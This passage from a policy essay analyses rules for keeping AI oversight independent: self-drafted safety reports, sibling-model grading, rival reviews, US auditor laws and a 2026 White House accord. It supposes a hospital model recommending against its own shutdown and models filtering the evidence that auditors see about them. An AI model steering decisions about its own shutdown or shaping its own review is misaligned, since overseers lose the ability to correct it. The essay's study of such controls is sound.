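| A drafts its own safety report | People or an unconnected model write the report | A writes it, and the report says so | A drafts the factual parts, and people check them and write the conclusions |
| A sibling grades A's tests | Unconnected graders do all the work | The developer states the relationship and any measured bias | The sibling grades, and unconnected graders repeat a random sample |
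| A rival's model reviews A | Barred if the rival gains from the result | The report states the rival's stake | The rival's model lists possible faults, and people check each one |
| Only A can explain its actions in an emergency | Staff act without the explanation | Staff hear the explanation and the recommendation, with a warning | Staff use the explanation but not the recommendation, and an outsider reviews the decision later |
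| A supplies raw logs without a recommendation | Barred | Allowed, with a note on who recorded and selected them | Allowed if the overseer can compare them with a complete copy |

Readers can easily set aside a separate, labelled review by the model, like the one in Anthropic's August risk report. They can't do that when A drafts the whole report, because its choices about what to include and emphasise affect all of the text. People who edit the draft may also start from A's framing and change too little. Barring A from writing the conclusions would add little work for people, since conclusions are usually a small part of the job. The factual parts take longer to write but are easier to check.

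The main problem with the sibling is the number of answers it grades. Suppose it grades 10,000 answers and passes 9,500. Unconnected graders re-mark a random 400 of those passes and reject 12, or 3%. If they are right, about 285 of the 9,500 passes were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 130 to 440. The developer can correct the overall pass rate with this estimate and pay for 400 outside grades instead of 10,000. But if as few as 10 wrong passes would make A unsafe, the sample is too small and a ban is better.

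The rival's model is safest as a source of specific criticisms. A reviewer that reports too many faults wastes the developer's time, but people can check a claim such as "A gives the wrong dose for children under two" and reject it if it is false. An overall verdict that A is unsafe is much harder to check. The mixed rule would also make a lenient rival less dangerous, because people would not treat an empty list of faults as approval.

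In the emergency case, suppose A manages the hospital's operating schedule and cancels 40 operations at three in the morning. The manager on duty has ten minutes to decide whether to shut A down. A's explanation is that a batch of anaesthetic is contaminated, and it recommends that she leave it running. A full ban would make her ignore information that could save lives. Under the mixed rule, she can use the explanation and call the pharmacy to check the batch number, but she must disregard A's recommendation about its own shutdown. If she can't reach the pharmacy, she has to weigh the harm from delaying 40 operations against the harm from using contaminated anaesthetic.

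An exception like this could easily become routine, so it should expire quickly, perhaps after 24 hours. It should also not be open to a hospital that needs A's explanation only because the hospital failed to keep its own records.

Even if A supplies only raw logs and recommends nothing, choosing which logs to supply is a judgment. If A wrote the entries in its own words, they are its account of events and may leave things out. A complete log from a separate recording system avoids both problems, and A would not need to supply it. The most useful thing the hospital can do here is therefore to start keeping such a log before it needs one.

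### What the law requires of human auditors

Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 on who may audit AI developers. The laws cover people and firms, but legislators had to settle some of the same questions that arise in the draft rules.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, requires developers of the most powerful models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. No other state requires this, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's two laws do not require developers to have audits. Under the first, the state will designate expert "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The second regulates auditors who check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

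| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Audits from January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| Ties to the developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The auditor must identify and manage conflicts | No tie that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Payment by the developer | Allowed if it does not depend on the result | Allowed at market rates if it does not depend on the result | Reasonable pay allowed |
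| Auditing one's own work | Not mentioned in the independence clause | Not mentioned in the criteria | Banned |
| Disclosure | The audit report describes the auditors' conflicts | The auditor reports yearly on relevant changes in its funding | The state publishes the auditor's registration details |

Illinois combines a ban with disclosure. The developer can't hire an auditor with a financial interest in it, and the audit report has to describe any conflicts among the people who did the work. WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, saw nothing in an early version of the bill to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being the auditor. Amendments then clarified who could do the job, but the act's definitions still don't explain what counts as a financial interest.

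AB 1405 comes closest to the self-grading rule. An auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who worked on the same subject for the company in the previous 12 months. If an auditor breaks these rules and doesn't correct the violation when given the chance, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead.

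An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

None of these laws takes away the developer's power to choose and pay its auditor. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance and health and concluded that AI audits would be effective only if auditors were selected and paid independently of the developer. The Gujarat experiment, in which a central fund paid randomly assigned auditors, supports this. According to DLA Piper (2026), the draft federal Great American AI Act would have the government license and oversee auditors, but developers would still hire them.

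The independence clauses also contain no rule on the AI systems that auditors use. They would not clearly forbid an auditor with no ties to a developer from having the developer's newest model grade the evidence. It is also unclear whether free credits like those METR received would count as a prohibited interest, as payments in kind can under the Stark law. Legislators could close the first gap by treating the ties of an auditor's AI tools as the auditor's own, with an exception for cases where no other tool can do the work.

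### The White House accord and the developers' pledges

The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check its internal controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

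Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to establish standards, so the firms under review will help decide what counts as a good review. Each company could keep its promise and still choose an evaluator that relies heavily on that company's own models.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services and could gain from stricter rules on who may provide them, a conflict the article discloses. Her question is still fair, because California's registration rule for auditors doesn't start until 2029.

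Officials from the administration's AI task force have since met the companies and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The government's new "Super Intelligence Force" is also due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by about the beginning of February 2027, within 120 days of its announcement on October 4.

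Anthropic's separate pledge to bring in independent evaluators could go further than the accord if the evaluators work inside the company and see the original records. Their independence will depend on who chooses them, who pays them, whether they can publish findings the company dislikes, and whether they use Claude to read the records. If they do use Claude, it could filter the evidence about Claude that they see.
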